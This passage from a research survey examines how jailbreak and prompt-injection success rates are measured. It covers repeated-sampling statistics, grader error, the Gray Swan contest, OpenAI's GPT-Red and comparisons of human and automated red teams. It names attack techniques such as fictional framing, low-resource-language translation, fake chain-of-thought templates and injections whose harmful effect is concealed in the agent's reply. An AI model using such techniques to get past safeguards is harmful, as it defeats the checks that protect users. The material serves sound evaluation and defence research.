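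Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, found a similar effect at a more ordinary temperature of 0.8. They sent Llama 2-chat 7B 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak, and a grader using the StrongREJECT rubric found no successes on a single try. After 100 tries, half of the requests had succeeded at least once. They also tested eight jailbreaks on the same model, with far fewer responses per request, and the best reached only 30%. An informal check by hand lowered the figure for the repeated requests to about 42%.

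### What an average hides

The formula gives the chance of success for one prompt, and it can be badly misleading when applied to an average over many prompts. For example, two systems might each be tested with 100 harmful prompts. In system A, every prompt succeeds 1% of the time. In system B, one prompt always succeeds and the other 99 never do. Both have an average success rate of 1% on a single try.

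| Tries per prompt | Prompts broken in system A (on average) | Prompts broken in system B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | about 10 | 1 |
| 100 | about 63 | 1 |
| 500 | about 99 | 1 |

System B has a single flaw that its developer can find and repair. No single prompt stands out for System A, but an attacker with a simple script could eventually succeed with almost all of them.

The same thing happened in the temperature experiment. Higher temperatures made many requests less likely to succeed but gave a small chance to others that had almost none. The average success rate hardly changed, but more requests succeeded at least once in 49 tries.

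For a given average success rate per attempt, the success rate over repeated tries is highest when every prompt has the same chance of succeeding, as in system A. Applying the formula to an average therefore gives an upper limit on the success rate over many tries. Working backwards from a measured success rate over many tries gives a lower limit on the average per attempt. Some scenarios in Gray Swan's test were probably easier to attack than others, so the estimates of 2.1% per attempt for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.6% for GPT-6 Astra are probably too low.

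Repeated tries can also change which model looks safer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent five open models 313 forbidden questions without jailbreaks. When the models always chose the most likely next word, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each gave harmful answers to 1.6% of the questions. With random sampling, Llama at first gave harmful answers to fewer questions than Qwen, but the order reversed after about 1,000 responses per question. After 10,000, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the questions and Qwen to 63.9%. The exact percentages are uncertain because even very rare false alarms by the grader add up over 10,000 tries.

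Few teams can run 10,000 tries for every prompt. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, tried to predict the result of 1,000 tries from 100. The obvious method, putting each prompt's success rate over 100 tries into the formula, wrongly assumes that a prompt that never succeeded never will. A prompt with a 0.5% chance of success per try has a 61% chance of failing all 100 tries, but it would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,000.

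Feng and colleagues instead estimated how the chances of success were spread across the whole set of prompts. They assumed that the spread follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for values between 0 and 1. When the number of tries rises from n to a larger number N, the share of unbroken prompts then shrinks roughly as follows:

share unbroken after N = share unbroken after n × (n ÷ N)^α.

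The number α is smaller when more prompts are very hard to break. Suppose 40% of prompts are still unbroken after 100 tries. With α = 0.5, about 13% would still be unbroken after 1,000 tries, compared with about 32% if α = 0.1. Across 12 combinations of attack, target and grader, the formula's predictions were wrong by an average of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for the obvious method. But the formula assumes that every prompt breaks eventually, so it would fail for system B.

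### Comparing models

To show that one model is safer than another, testers need the same definition of success, the same goals, the same number of tries and equally capable attackers for both. They also need to match the settings and safeguards, which can change the results. Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, failed about eleven times as often through the API as on claude.ai. Attacks developed against only one of the models put that model at a disadvantage.

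Even with all of this held fixed, a grader's errors can make one model look safer than another. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the grader judges about 80% of the responses from each correctly. If the grader catches 76% of the successful attacks on the first system and wrongly flags 16% of the failed ones, the measured success rate is 46%. If it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30% on the second, the measured rate is 60%. The true rate is the same for both systems, so the 14-point gap comes entirely from the grader.

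The choice of grader can also change which model appears safer. In tests by Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based grader gave one jailbreak a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT grader gave it 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet. Without reliable human labels for both models' responses, these rates can't show which ranking is right.

Poorly chosen prompts can make all the models look unsafe. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, but one request is for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten requests about political activity against OpenAI's policy. They judged that complying with one would clearly break the policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Many of the requests asked whether the model could do something,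 such as write campaign scripts, without giving enough detail to do it. A high success rate on these requests is poor evidence that a model is dangerous.

One model's rates for different risks are also hard to compare, because the prompts for one risk may be more cleverly written than those for another. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the comparison would be meaningful if both sets of prompts were sampled from real user requests, since the rates would then reflect ordinary use.

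### Comparing a system before and after a repair

To show that a repair worked, a developer should keep the goals, grader, number of tries and attacker's resources the same as in the original test. The developer should search for new attacks as well as rerun the old ones, because the repair may block only the old ones. In the Rainbow Teaming experiment, retraining stopped almost all the old attacks, but a new search still found many that worked.

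The change also has to be larger than chance would easily explain. Suppose the railway company repairs its assistant, and the number of successful attacks falls from 12 to 5 out of 400. If the repair had done nothing, the 17 successes would still split at least this unevenly about one time in seven. The uncertainty is actually greater, because the 400 attacks are versions of only 40 ideas, and versions of the same idea tend to succeed or fail together. Testing more ideas would reduce the uncertainty more than adding rewordings.

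### Comparing attacks

To claim that one attack is stronger than another, researchers should use the same target, settings, goals and grader, and let each attack collect the same number of responses. Nguyen and colleagues show how much the number of responses can matter. Against the open model Vicuna 7B, an attack called DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional story, succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each. A rewriting attack, which could collect up to 25 responses per request, succeeded on 64%. When they allowed both attacks at most five responses, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and the rewriting attack on 16%. They had also reduced the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

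Feng and colleagues found another reversal when they gave two attacks more tries against GPT-4.1 mini. Randomly changing letters and capitals worked less often on the first try than ADV-LLM, a model trained to write attacks, but overtook it by 15 tries. After 1,000 tries, the random changes had succeeded on 92.6% of prompts and ADV-LLM on 75.2%.

Attacks that use the same number of responses can require different amounts of effort. GCG needs hundreds of rounds of calculation and access to a model's inner workings, while other attacks use additional models to write and judge their prompts. For attacks with adjustable settings, the success rate also depends on how many configurations are tried. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (Maple, Kumar and Tapwal, 2026) compared the success rate of the best single configuration with the share of prompts on which at least one configuration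 succeeded. The second figure was 18 to 33 percentage points higher, so the best configuration's score greatly understated what an attacker who tried them all could achieve.

The grader can also change the ranking of attacks. Nguyen and colleagues translated requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. This attack ranked first of eight, with a 96.0% success rate, when any response without refusal phrases counted as a success, but last, with a 2.7% success rate, under the StrongREJECT rubric. The researchers reviewed 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 had merely translated the request back into English.

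Any new attack also needs a baseline in which researchers allow the plain request the same number of attempts. Otherwise, they can't tell how much of the success comes from the attack and how much from asking repeatedly.

### Tracking one suite over time

A company that only wants to compare versions of its own product can partly control for grader bias by running the same prompts with the same grader on every version. Suppose the grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 2% of safe responses, whichever version it grades. The reported change between versions is then 90% − 2% = 88% of the real change, so it has the right direction and is only slightly too small.

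But the same test can measure different things when it is run on two versions of a model. In one of Chouldechova and colleagues' examples, developers include a test's questions in the new version's training data without the testers' knowledge. The score rises even if the model has only learned those questions. The grader's accuracy can also change if the new version has a different style, such as explaining its concerns at length where the old version gave a stock refusal. The company should keep some prompts out of training and check the grader against fresh human labels for each version.

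Attack success rates can sometimes be compared even when the tests are not identical. A company that wants to measure toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of it for both English and French, but has to use different prompts and perhaps different graders for each language.

A suite that never changes can also become less relevant. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers should keep refining their measurements, as the car industry has done. In Europe, for example, "crashworthiness" expanded to include the safety of pedestrians and cyclists. A manufacturer that kept only the older tests could have reported steady progress without making its cars safer for pedestrians or cyclists.

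A company can improve its test suite and still compare results over time if it also runs older versions of its product on the new tests. OpenAI does this in its system cards, so readers don't have to rely on scores from older cards. In September 2026, OpenAI updated some of its alignment tests less than three weeks after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, and added Astra's results on the new versions to the appendix.

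This solution has limits, because OpenAI's scores for older models come from their latest versions, which may behave differently from the versions it first released. Changes in method can also make earlier results impossible to check. For example, OpenAI could not fairly test the failure-rate forecasts in its GPT-5.5 card because it had since significantly changed the simulation behind them.

With these precautions, a company can use a fixed suite of tests to see whether a new version fails more or less often on those tests than the last one did. Consistent testing alone cannot show how often attacks will succeed in real use, or whether a competitor's product is safer.

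### What to report with a rate

Chouldechova and colleagues found that studies often define their success rates ambiguously, and that the published code often leaves out the calculation. Some researchers use the common term "Top-1" for the share of goals achieved by at least one of many attacks, while others use it for the success rate of the single best attack across all goals. If two attacks each achieve a different half of the goals, the success rate is 100% by the first definition and 50% by the second.

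The table combines the main recommendations of Chouldechova and colleagues and Nguyen and colleagues, and applies them to the railway company's test.

| What to state | Railway company's test |
|---|---|
| What counts as success | The staff code appears in the reply |
| What the percentage counts | Attempts: 12 successes out of 400, or 3% |
| The goals and where the attacks came from | One goal, 40 attacks by employees and nine rewordings of each |
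| What the attacker knows and controls | One message from a customer who has not seen the instructions |
| Number of tries and when they stop | One reply to each message, with no second try |
| The exact target | Version of the assistant, its settings and instructions, with filters on |
| The grader and its error rates | A search for the exact code, checked against a sample of replies read by people |
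| A baseline | A plain request for the code, sent 400 times |
| Uncertainty | How much the result varies when the company repeats the whole test |

When attackers get several tries, Nguyen and colleagues recommend plotting the share of goals achieved against the number of tries. OpenAI's chart of the Gray Swan results is a simple version, showing the chance of at least one success within 1, 10 and 15 tries. Testers should also save every response and its grade, so others can recalculate the rate for a different number of tries or with a better grader.

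## Automated tests set against human red teams

An automated test suite can miss problems that a skilled person would find in an afternoon, even if the developer counts failures correctly. Developers check for this by comparing automated tests with the work of human red teams. They can use human findings as test cases, or as a list of known failures that the suite should rediscover. They can also have people and software attack the same target independently, to see which breaks it more often.

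Using human findings as test cases makes a suite more realistic. OpenAI did this for DALL-E 3 when it had GPT-4 expand its testers' prompts. But a suite built from known failures will catch them, so catching them doesn't show whether it can find others. The other two comparisons test that, as long as the people who built the suite hadn't seen the human findings.

### Rediscovering known failures

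Suppose the railway company hires testers who find 40 types of failure in its assistant. Other employees, who haven't seen these results, build an automated suite that reproduces 28 of them. The suite's recall, the share of known failures that it finds, is:

28 ÷ 40 = 70%.

If the 40 types of failure are a fair sample of what human testers could find, the 95% confidence interval for the share the suite catches runs from about 55% to 82%. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either side would require a sample of more than 300 types.

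Recall also depends on how the testers sort failures into types. If six of the 12 missed types are the same refund trick in six languages, merging them into one would leave 35 types and raise recall to 80%. Severity doesn't affect recall, so a leaked staff code counts as much as a wrong platform number.

Recall doesn't measure how many failures both sides missed, but the method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake can give a rough answer. Suppose the suite found 50 types of failure, including the 28 that human testers also found. If it catches 70% of all failures, as it did with the human findings, the total is about 71. People and software have found 62 between them, which leaves about nine undiscovered. But some failures are easy for both sides to find and others are hard for both, so the real number of undiscovered failures is probably higher.

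A recall score can also leave out useful work. *AgentXploit* (2026) describes software that looks for weaknesses in the code of AI agents. The researchers scored it on how many attack paths it recovered from a list of known ones. It also found eight unlisted vulnerabilities in four projects, which added nothing to its score.

Missed failures are worth investigating individually. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), an AI agent called ARTEMIS and human professionals looked for flaws in an ordinary computer network. ARTEMIS missed four flaws that people had found. When the researchers gave it hints, it found each of the four at least once, so it had the technical skill but hadn't recognised where to look. With only vague hints, it tended to report a lesser flaw on the same machine and move on.

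### The Gray Swan contest

Much of the human evidence on indirect prompt injection comes from a public contest that Gray Swan ran in late 2025. In the contest, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes and made about 272,000 attack attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*).

In each scenario, an AI agent was partway through a task for a user, such as checking for urgent emails. The attacker wrote part of something the agent was about to read, such as a marketing email. The attacker could see the conversation so far and knew which harmful action to aim for, such as marking an email about a contract deadline as read. In 39 of the scenarios, a program checked whether the agent had taken that action. In 34, a model graded the agent's final reply, and the attack failed if the reply revealed it.

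Of all the attempts, 8,648 succeeded, or 3.2%. The rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The rates per scenario were far higher. Entrants broke Opus at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results, and Gemini in all 37. (The other four belonged to a pilot round.)

The concealment rule lowered these rates considerably. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its reply hid the attack in only about half of those cases. Opus took the action much less often and hid it only about a quarter of the time. The attackers also had the advantage of seeing the whole conversation beforehand, which a real attacker seldom would.

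The contest's results depended heavily on a few people. The 50 most active entrants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The most widely effective attack was a template that presented the exchange as a simulation, and it worked with only small changes in 21 scenarios and on nine models. A single entrant contributed all 63 versions of it, so the contest might have missed the attack without that person.

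Gray Swan saved 2,679 of the contest's successful attacks as a benchmark. Their difficulty depends on which model they first broke. The attacks that had broken Opus worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time, while none of those that had broken Qwen3 VL, an open model from Alibaba, worked on Opus. But the benchmark contains 276 attacks that first broke Qwen and only 44 that first broke Opus, so a robust model can score well without facing many difficult cases.

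Stored attacks also go out of date. When OpenAI reran the contest's human attacks on GPT-5.6, none of them worked, though the grader wrongly marked one as a success. GPT-Red, which could write new attacks and revise them, still broke the model, but in less than 4% of its attempts.

### GPT-Red against the contest's entrants

OpenAI built an internal copy of the contest and had GPT-Red attack GPT-5.1, one of the 13 original targets. OpenAI announced in July 2026 that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of scenarios, compared with 13% for people. The human figure is based on attacks that entrants wrote during the original contest, not on a new trial, and GPT-Red and the entrants worked under different conditions.

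| Condition | People in the contest | GPT-Red in the copy |
|---|---|---|
| Tries | Several allowed, with effort left to each entrant | Repeated trials on the target, then one final attack |
| Feedback | The target's behaviour, and a verdict on request | The target's behaviour, and in some set-ups its word probabilities and graders' comments |
| Preparation | Anything from none to years of practice | A very large training run against OpenAI's models up to GPT-5.5 |
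| Choice of target | Free to switch between anonymous models | GPT-5.1 |
| Concealment | Required in 34 of 41 scenarios | Not stated |

OpenAI does not report how many attempts either side made. GPT-5.1 was in only the second of the contest's two main rounds and received fewer attempts than the other models.

The 13% is probably not the share of scenarios that people broke as a group, although the announcement's wording might suggest that. Gray Swan's benchmark includes 109 successful human attacks on GPT-5.1, with no more than nine for any one scenario, so people must have broken GPT-5.1 in at least 13 scenarios. That would be at least 32% even if GPT-5.1 faced all 41 scenarios, and it probably faced fewer because it missed the first main round. If it faced 20, for example, people broke at least 65% of them.

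OpenAI's technical paper on GPT-Red calls the figures average attack success rates. The 13% may therefore be the average success of individual human attacks, although a difference between the contest and OpenAI's copy of it could also explain the figure. Another clue in the paper is that an ordinary GPT-5.5 did about as well as the people when it wrote a single attack without first trying it on the target. It improved substantially once it could test and revise its attacks, and GPT-Red did better still.

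Requiring only the human attacks to stay concealed would also have widened the gap. Among the most robust models in the contest, 24% to 46% of the attacks that triggered the harmful action also passed the concealment check. Dividing 13% by the lowest share, 24%, gives 54%, so the rule alone probably can't account for GPT-Red's lead.

GPT-Red is evidently much stronger than a typical contest entry. It is less clear whether it would beat all the entrants together, given the same target and rules. OpenAI cautions that the result does not show GPT-Red is better than people in general, because people may think of scenarios or kinds of attack that it would not consider. In this comparison, people had already designed every scenario and chosen every goal, so GPT-Red did not have to come up with its own.

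### Many people against one automated search

In an earlier comparison, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), human red teams did better than automated attacks. The researchers tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, most of whose designers had reported that attacks almost never succeeded. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, success rates exceeded 90% for most of them.

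The researchers tested some of the injection defences with both an automated search and a public contest, which had more than 500 entrants and $20,000 in prizes. In the search, a language model rewrote promising attacks using feedback from the target and scores from a second model. The search could query the target up to 800 times per scenario. The tests used AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks for agents that work with tools such as email and calendars.

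People and an automated search both attempted 29 scenarios, each combining a task, a model and a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%. But the human result combines many people's attempts, and the search ran only once per scenario. The researchers expect the search would also have done better with several independent runs, because its results varied a lot between runs.

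The results are closer when the search is compared with one person at a time. Only three people attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in about 75%, roughly two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search. This comparison is still imperfect because people put more effort into some scenarios than others.

The contest's rules made the task harder for people than for the automated search. An entry won points only if the agent carried out the planted instruction and also finished the user's original task, while the search only had to get the planted instruction carried out. The researchers dropped the extra condition when they counted human successes for their main results, but entrants had still been working to meet it. Entrants also scored more for shorter attacks and did not know whether a defence was in place, whereas the search received a filter's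 confidence scores when attacking it. These differences make the people's 100% result more impressive, though entrants still had the advantage of numbers.

Nasr and colleagues counted human success differently from OpenAI, which explains part of the conflict between their results. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against a defence called MELON, whichever model it was protecting. An average over individual attacks would make the entrants look weak, even though as a group they broke all 29 shared scenarios. The automated attackers also differed, since Nasr and colleagues' search used a general model instructed to attack, while OpenAI, nine months later, used GPT-Red, a model it had trained specifically for the job.

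The study also shows that developers who rely on a fixed test suite can miss weaknesses. AgentDojo's standard attack template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even when the model had no added defence, but the search succeeded against the same undefended model in 75% of scenarios.

### Attackers who choose their own method

*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) compared manual and automated attacks on Crucible, a free practice site run by the security company Dreadnode. The data covered 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges, many of which involved getting a protected model to reveal a secret. Users solved a challenge 69.5% of the time when they automated at least some of their attempts at it, and 47.6% of the time when they worked entirely by hand.

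The users chose their own methods, and those who could write attack software may have been more skilled or more determined to begin with. They also made many more attempts, averaging 472.5 per automated session compared with 8.0 per manual session. If every attempt had the same independent 0.5% chance of success, eight attempts would succeed at least once about 4% of the time and 472 about 91%, so a large gap in success rates could arise even if each automated attempt were no better than a manual one.

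The number of attempts also helped determine which group a session belonged to. The researchers couldn't see directly whether a user was running software, so they inferred it from timing, content and volume. They began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and most of those with ten or fewer as manual. There is probably some bias in the opposite direction, because users tend to solve easy challenges by hand before software is worth writing.

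In more than half of the cases in the automated group, the user also worked on the challenge by hand. The success rate was 63.1% for these mixed cases and 76.9% for purely automated ones. Users may have turned to software only after failing by hand, so the difference doesn't show that human involvement lowers the success rate. The study is good evidence that persistence helps, but it can't separate the effect of automation from that of the number of tries or the user's skill.

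### Making the comparison fair

A fairer trial would set the effort in advance. *Beyond Automation* (2026) describes such a trial in ordinary network security. The researchers recruited 40 testers, paired them by experience, and randomly assigned one of each pair to work with a language model and the other without one. Everyone had eight hours on identical copies of a network. The researchers also ran the language model alone with the same testing budget. A developer could use the same design for an AI application, although software can make many more attempts than a person in the same time.

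Organisers who can't control how much effort attackers make can still record it. In *IH-Challenge* (2026), 127 remote workers used direct prompt injection against GPT-5 Mini and could revise their attacks. They succeeded in 36.2% of 271 tasks, with an average of about 33 attempts per task. After further training, the model failed in only 11.7% of tasks, even though the attackers made more attempts at each one. Another team could therefore give an automated attacker 33 tries at the same tasks and compare the results.

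Human and automated red teams also need similar instructions for a fair comparison. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 manual and 190 automated examples of red-teaming. People were frequently told what they must not do, while attacker models were often told that ethical limits didn't apply. A human team could therefore find fewer failures partly because its rules prohibited some attacks that the software used.

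The same attacker got different results when given different instructions. Feffer and colleagues adapted five real sets of instructions into 45 versions and had one attacker model use them for 22,500 attacks on five open models. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they explicitly defined the harm. Very general and very specific descriptions of the risk both led to more successful attacks than those in between.

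A developer who only wants to find weaknesses doesn't need to know whether people or software are better at finding them. *Render Before Reading* (2026), a study of a defence against injection, also combines results from different attackers. Each scenario pairs a user task with an attacker's goal, and it counts as compromised if any attack on it succeeds, whether a person or software wrote the attack. If people broke 10 scenarios and software broke 12, the combined total could be anywhere from 12 to 22. A total near 22 would mean that they found mostly different weaknesses, so dropping either would leave many undiscovered.

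### Harmful content and hallucination

Direct comparisons are scarcer outside prompt injection. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) quotes a peer review that summarises one, in which people and automated attackers tried to get past three defences for open models using HarmBench's harmful requests. People succeeded on 51.7%, 75.4% and 87.9% of requests against the three defences, while all the automated attacks combined succeeded on 8.3%, 10.0% and 68.3%.

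These gaps are large, especially since the automated side combined several methods. But the human attackers spread their requests over several messages, which may account for part of their lead. The experiment also appears to date from 2024, before developers had attackers like GPT-Red, so it can't show how people would compare with the best automated attackers of 2026. OpenAI says that GPT-Red has so far had less training on multi-turn attacks and on jailbreaks that break content policies, so its success with injection may not carry over to those attacks.

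Most of the available evidence on hallucination concerns whether software can recognise a failure at all. *Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026) tested this on replies from mental-health chatbots. An ordinary model grader correctly judged whether a reply contained a hallucination only 54% of the time. Adding features based on the knowledge of experts in therapeutic communication made the results more reliable. An automated attacker guided by the ordinary grader would often misidentify which of its questions had produced a false answer.

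Automated tests can still show experts what they would struggle to observe themselves. *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) used software to test chatbots as therapists for simulated patients over time. The simulated patients rated Character.AI's chatbot highly, but it also had many adverse outcomes. One clinician recognised the pattern from early in their own career, when clients had liked them but made little progress. The clinicians said that such long-term risks were hard to capture in any other way. From the software's long record of treatment, they could explain why a well-liked chatbot might be a poor therapist.

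### What people and software each find

Software can keep trying long after a person would have given up. In one Crucible challenge, an automated session failed 613 times to read a hidden database table before a slightly different request worked. In another, a person obtained a secret in 12 attempts by presenting the request as a riddle. These are single cases, but they fit the pattern Mulla and colleagues describe, in which software systematically tries variations and people more often change the whole approach.

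Automated red-teaming can produce many attacks without producing many different strategies. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy among the attacks their automated search produced. In *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), an attacker's attempts at the same goal became 37% to 39% less varied over 12 rounds, while its success rate stayed above the starting level. The researchers ended each run when variety had fallen by a set amount, so the experiment shows that variety can fall but not how far it usually falls. Changes in the length of the attacks also caused part of the decline.

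Human red-teamers and trained attacker models sometimes arrive at the same idea. Entrants in the Gray Swan contest used the same "Fake Chain-of-Thought" strategy that an early version of GPT-Red discovered, and it had the highest success rate of any strategy Dziemian and colleagues identified. GPT-Red can therefore find strategies that also work for skilled people, at least when someone has specified the setting and the goal.

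Choosing a test's setting and goal often requires knowledge of the people who will use the product. Suppose a housing charity's assistant gives tenants in Scotland advice that is correct only under English law. A housing adviser in Glasgow would notice the error immediately. An automated suite could include thousands of questions about rent and eviction without mentioning Scotland, and even if it did, a grader unable to distinguish Scottish from English law would pass the answer. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) draws a similar conclusion from earlier studies, which found that automation provides broader coverage but lacks the context needed to identify real-world harms.

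This helps explain why automated attackers have made such clear progress with prompt injection, where a program can often check whether an attack worked and the attacker gets mostly reliable feedback. Feedback is less reliable when success depends on medical, legal or cultural judgement, and asking an expert to check each attempt would cancel much of the saving from automation.

The trials so far don't prove that the type of task determines whether people or automated attackers do better. People beat an automated search at injection in October 2025, even though a program could check the results. The best evidence for automation comes from a 2026 attacker that OpenAI trained mainly on injection, while the harmful-content figures come from much older attackers. Some of the apparent difference between tasks may only reflect where developers have spent the most on training.

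New human comparisons are also becoming harder to arrange. In October 2026, Gray Swan opened an injection contest with $300,000 in prizes, its largest yet. Its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, said that when the platform started in 2024, skilled entrants could usually jailbreak even the best-protected models within about a day (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The top performer on the original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Models have since become much harder to break, and attacking agents takes more technical knowledge than tricking a chatbot. Fredrikson said that fewer people are now both able and willing to do the work.

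## What the people who run the tests report

System cards contain failure rates, but little about how testers work or what a company does with their findings. Interviews, user studies and testers' own accounts supply some of this, including when testing starts, what obstructs it and whether testers find a tool useful. But a tester who likes a new tool may still miss as many failures as before, so these sources can't show whether a way of working catches more. Measuring that requires a controlled comparison or a list of known failures to check against.

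### Testing under pressure

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or closely related work. They found the first interviewees on LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others. The first two interviews helped refine the questions. Of the other 15 people, six worked inside technology companies, five were university researchers, two worked for outside testing firms and two worked on government projects. More than half had under a year's experience. The sample is too small and too junior to show how common any problem is, and some problems may reflect Chinese regulation.

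Red-teaming usually came late. Eleven interviewees said it began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes began just before release. Repairing a serious flaw then meant reopening finished work, which managers didn't always welcome. One tester said his boss was hinting by the fifth day of an exercise that the defenders, called the blue team, should win. Another tester's group got into the systems behind a weather-forecasting product, paused its sensors and generated false disaster reports. Managers first thought the reports might make good social media promotion, then angrily ordered the attacks to stop. According to the tester, the defenders had no way to repair the flaw.

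Some teams tested little beyond what a regulator might check. An engineer at an online retailer said her company did not want to be the least compliant on AI safety, but would "aim to be the second least". An outside expert testing a government chatbot received a list of 4,000 to 5,000 sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. At a social media company, four people divided up a keyword list and discussed only the words on it. A dangerous answer that used none of the listed words would pass such a test.

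Red-teamers often had little standing in their organisations. One government project had six junior testers and 17 senior engineers, and another red team consisted of four part-time interns. Most employers offered no formal psychological support, even to people who labelled violent or pornographic output. One woman said her managers had gradually moved the job of checking AI-generated pornography from men to women, who they thought were less likely to quit.

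Eleven of the 15 testers had high hopes for automated tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which some called inaccurate or a poor fit for their work. These complaints predate GPT-Red, and the researchers did not check them against the tools' results. A few testers had found narrower uses for AI. One used ChatGPT to write many versions of a convincing piece of misinformation, and his whole team adopted the method.

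### Microsoft's account of its own red team

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes a much better-resourced team, Microsoft's AI Red Team, which carried out over 80 operations on more than 100 products between 2021 and October 2024. Applications and features made up 45% of the products, models 24%, plugins 16% and copilots (Microsoft's name for its AI assistants) 15%, according to SC Media's *Microsoft shares insights from red teaming 100 GenAI products*. The team carried out 67 operations in 2024, according to the news site DIGIT, and more than 100 in 2025, according to Microsoft.

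Bullwinkel and colleagues were writing about their own team and chose which cases to publish. They don't say how many failures the team found or what share of them Microsoft fixed. Their paper is good evidence of how experienced testers divide the work between people and software, but not of how well that division works.

As the number of products grew, the team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built the PyRIT toolkit to automate part of the work. It still relies on people to decide which risks matter, design attacks on whole systems and recognise new kinds of harm. Model graders worked well for simple judgements, such as whether a response contained hate speech, but the team turned to human experts for medicine, cybersecurity and weapons. This assessment is nearly two years old, and the best models now know far more about all three subjects.

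In one case, testers posed as distressed chatbot users who had lost a loved one, wanted mental health advice or intended to harm themselves, and kept the conversations going over several messages. No attacker is involved in this scenario, and an answer can be harmful without containing anything a content filter would detect. The team was therefore working with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine on guidelines that describe the scenario, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and rank the possible harm to the user by severity.

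In another case, the team looked for gender bias in an image generator. It wrote prompts about people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without specifying their gender, generated 50 images from each prompt, and labelled the people's genders by hand. Fifty images per prompt are enough to reveal a strong tendency, but too few to find rare failures reliably.

### Bringing in outside expertise

Even a large team lacks some of the knowledge it needs. Microsoft's testers found that the Phi-3.5 models' refusals held up surprisingly well in Chinese, Spanish and Dutch, although the models' safety training had been in English. Bullwinkel and colleagues did not assume that the same would be true of languages with less training data, or that a translated test would capture what counts as harmful in another culture.

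In July 2026, Microsoft announced an External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) to bring in more outside expertise. Siva Kumar (2026), in *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, argues that no single internal team can have all the specialist, linguistic and regional knowledge needed to find the most serious failures. Through the alliance, Microsoft has funded 18 university laboratories on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join red-teaming operations directly.

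The gifts are unrestricted, so the laboratories choose their own research and do not have to test products for Microsoft. This protects their independence, but the 18 grants should not be counted as 18 extra red teams. The University of Washington and New York University each received a modest $25,000, as Pistorius (2026) and NYU (2026) reported, and the total would be $450,000 if every laboratory received the same. The specialist network is more likely to affect testing before release, but Microsoft's announcement describes plans for it and no findings yet.

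### Working alongside an automated tool

Two studies from 2026 observed people using AI to help attack a system. Deng and colleagues built an interactive version of their persona method and tried it with 11 industry practitioners who evaluate and red-team generative AI. They recruited participants through their own network and those participants' contacts. Each person spent about 10 minutes writing attacks by hand, 10 using fixed categories of risk and attack style, and 30 using the persona tool. Everyone followed this order, so practice and fatigue could have affected their results with the persona tool.

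The participants valued the tool's suggestions mainly because they helped them avoid repetitive thinking. One compared the process to brainstorming ideas for cocktails without having to follow any of them. Another wrote a persona for a product designer, and the tool produced a request for a speech against spending time on accessibility. The participant hadn't thought of that approach, and it worked. But one participant noticed that most of the generated prompts sounded like an outsider describing a group rather than a member of it.

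People who edited the generated prompts more had more successful attacks (a correlation of 0.79, where 1 is perfect), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). One participant made nine edits and succeeded four times. The person who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded. Deng and colleagues suggest that refining prompts is a better use of time than inventing more personas. The pattern may also arise because each edit is another chance to succeed, and time spent on personas leaves less for editing. With 11 people, the true correlation for edits could plausibly be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.94.

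*Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, published in September 2026, starts from the question of which auditing tasks people should keep. The researchers, some of them at eBay, held 15 consultations over four months with three practitioners who had audited AI in online retail. They then built a system for testing a shopping assistant and divided the tasks as follows.

| Task | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Think of attacks | A model suggests them, and the auditor chooses, edits or ignores them |
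| Read the replies and decide what to try next | The auditor |
| Identify failures | A model flags them, and the auditor confirms or dismisses each one |
| Write the report | A model drafts it, and the auditor revises it |
| Group the findings from many audits | A model |
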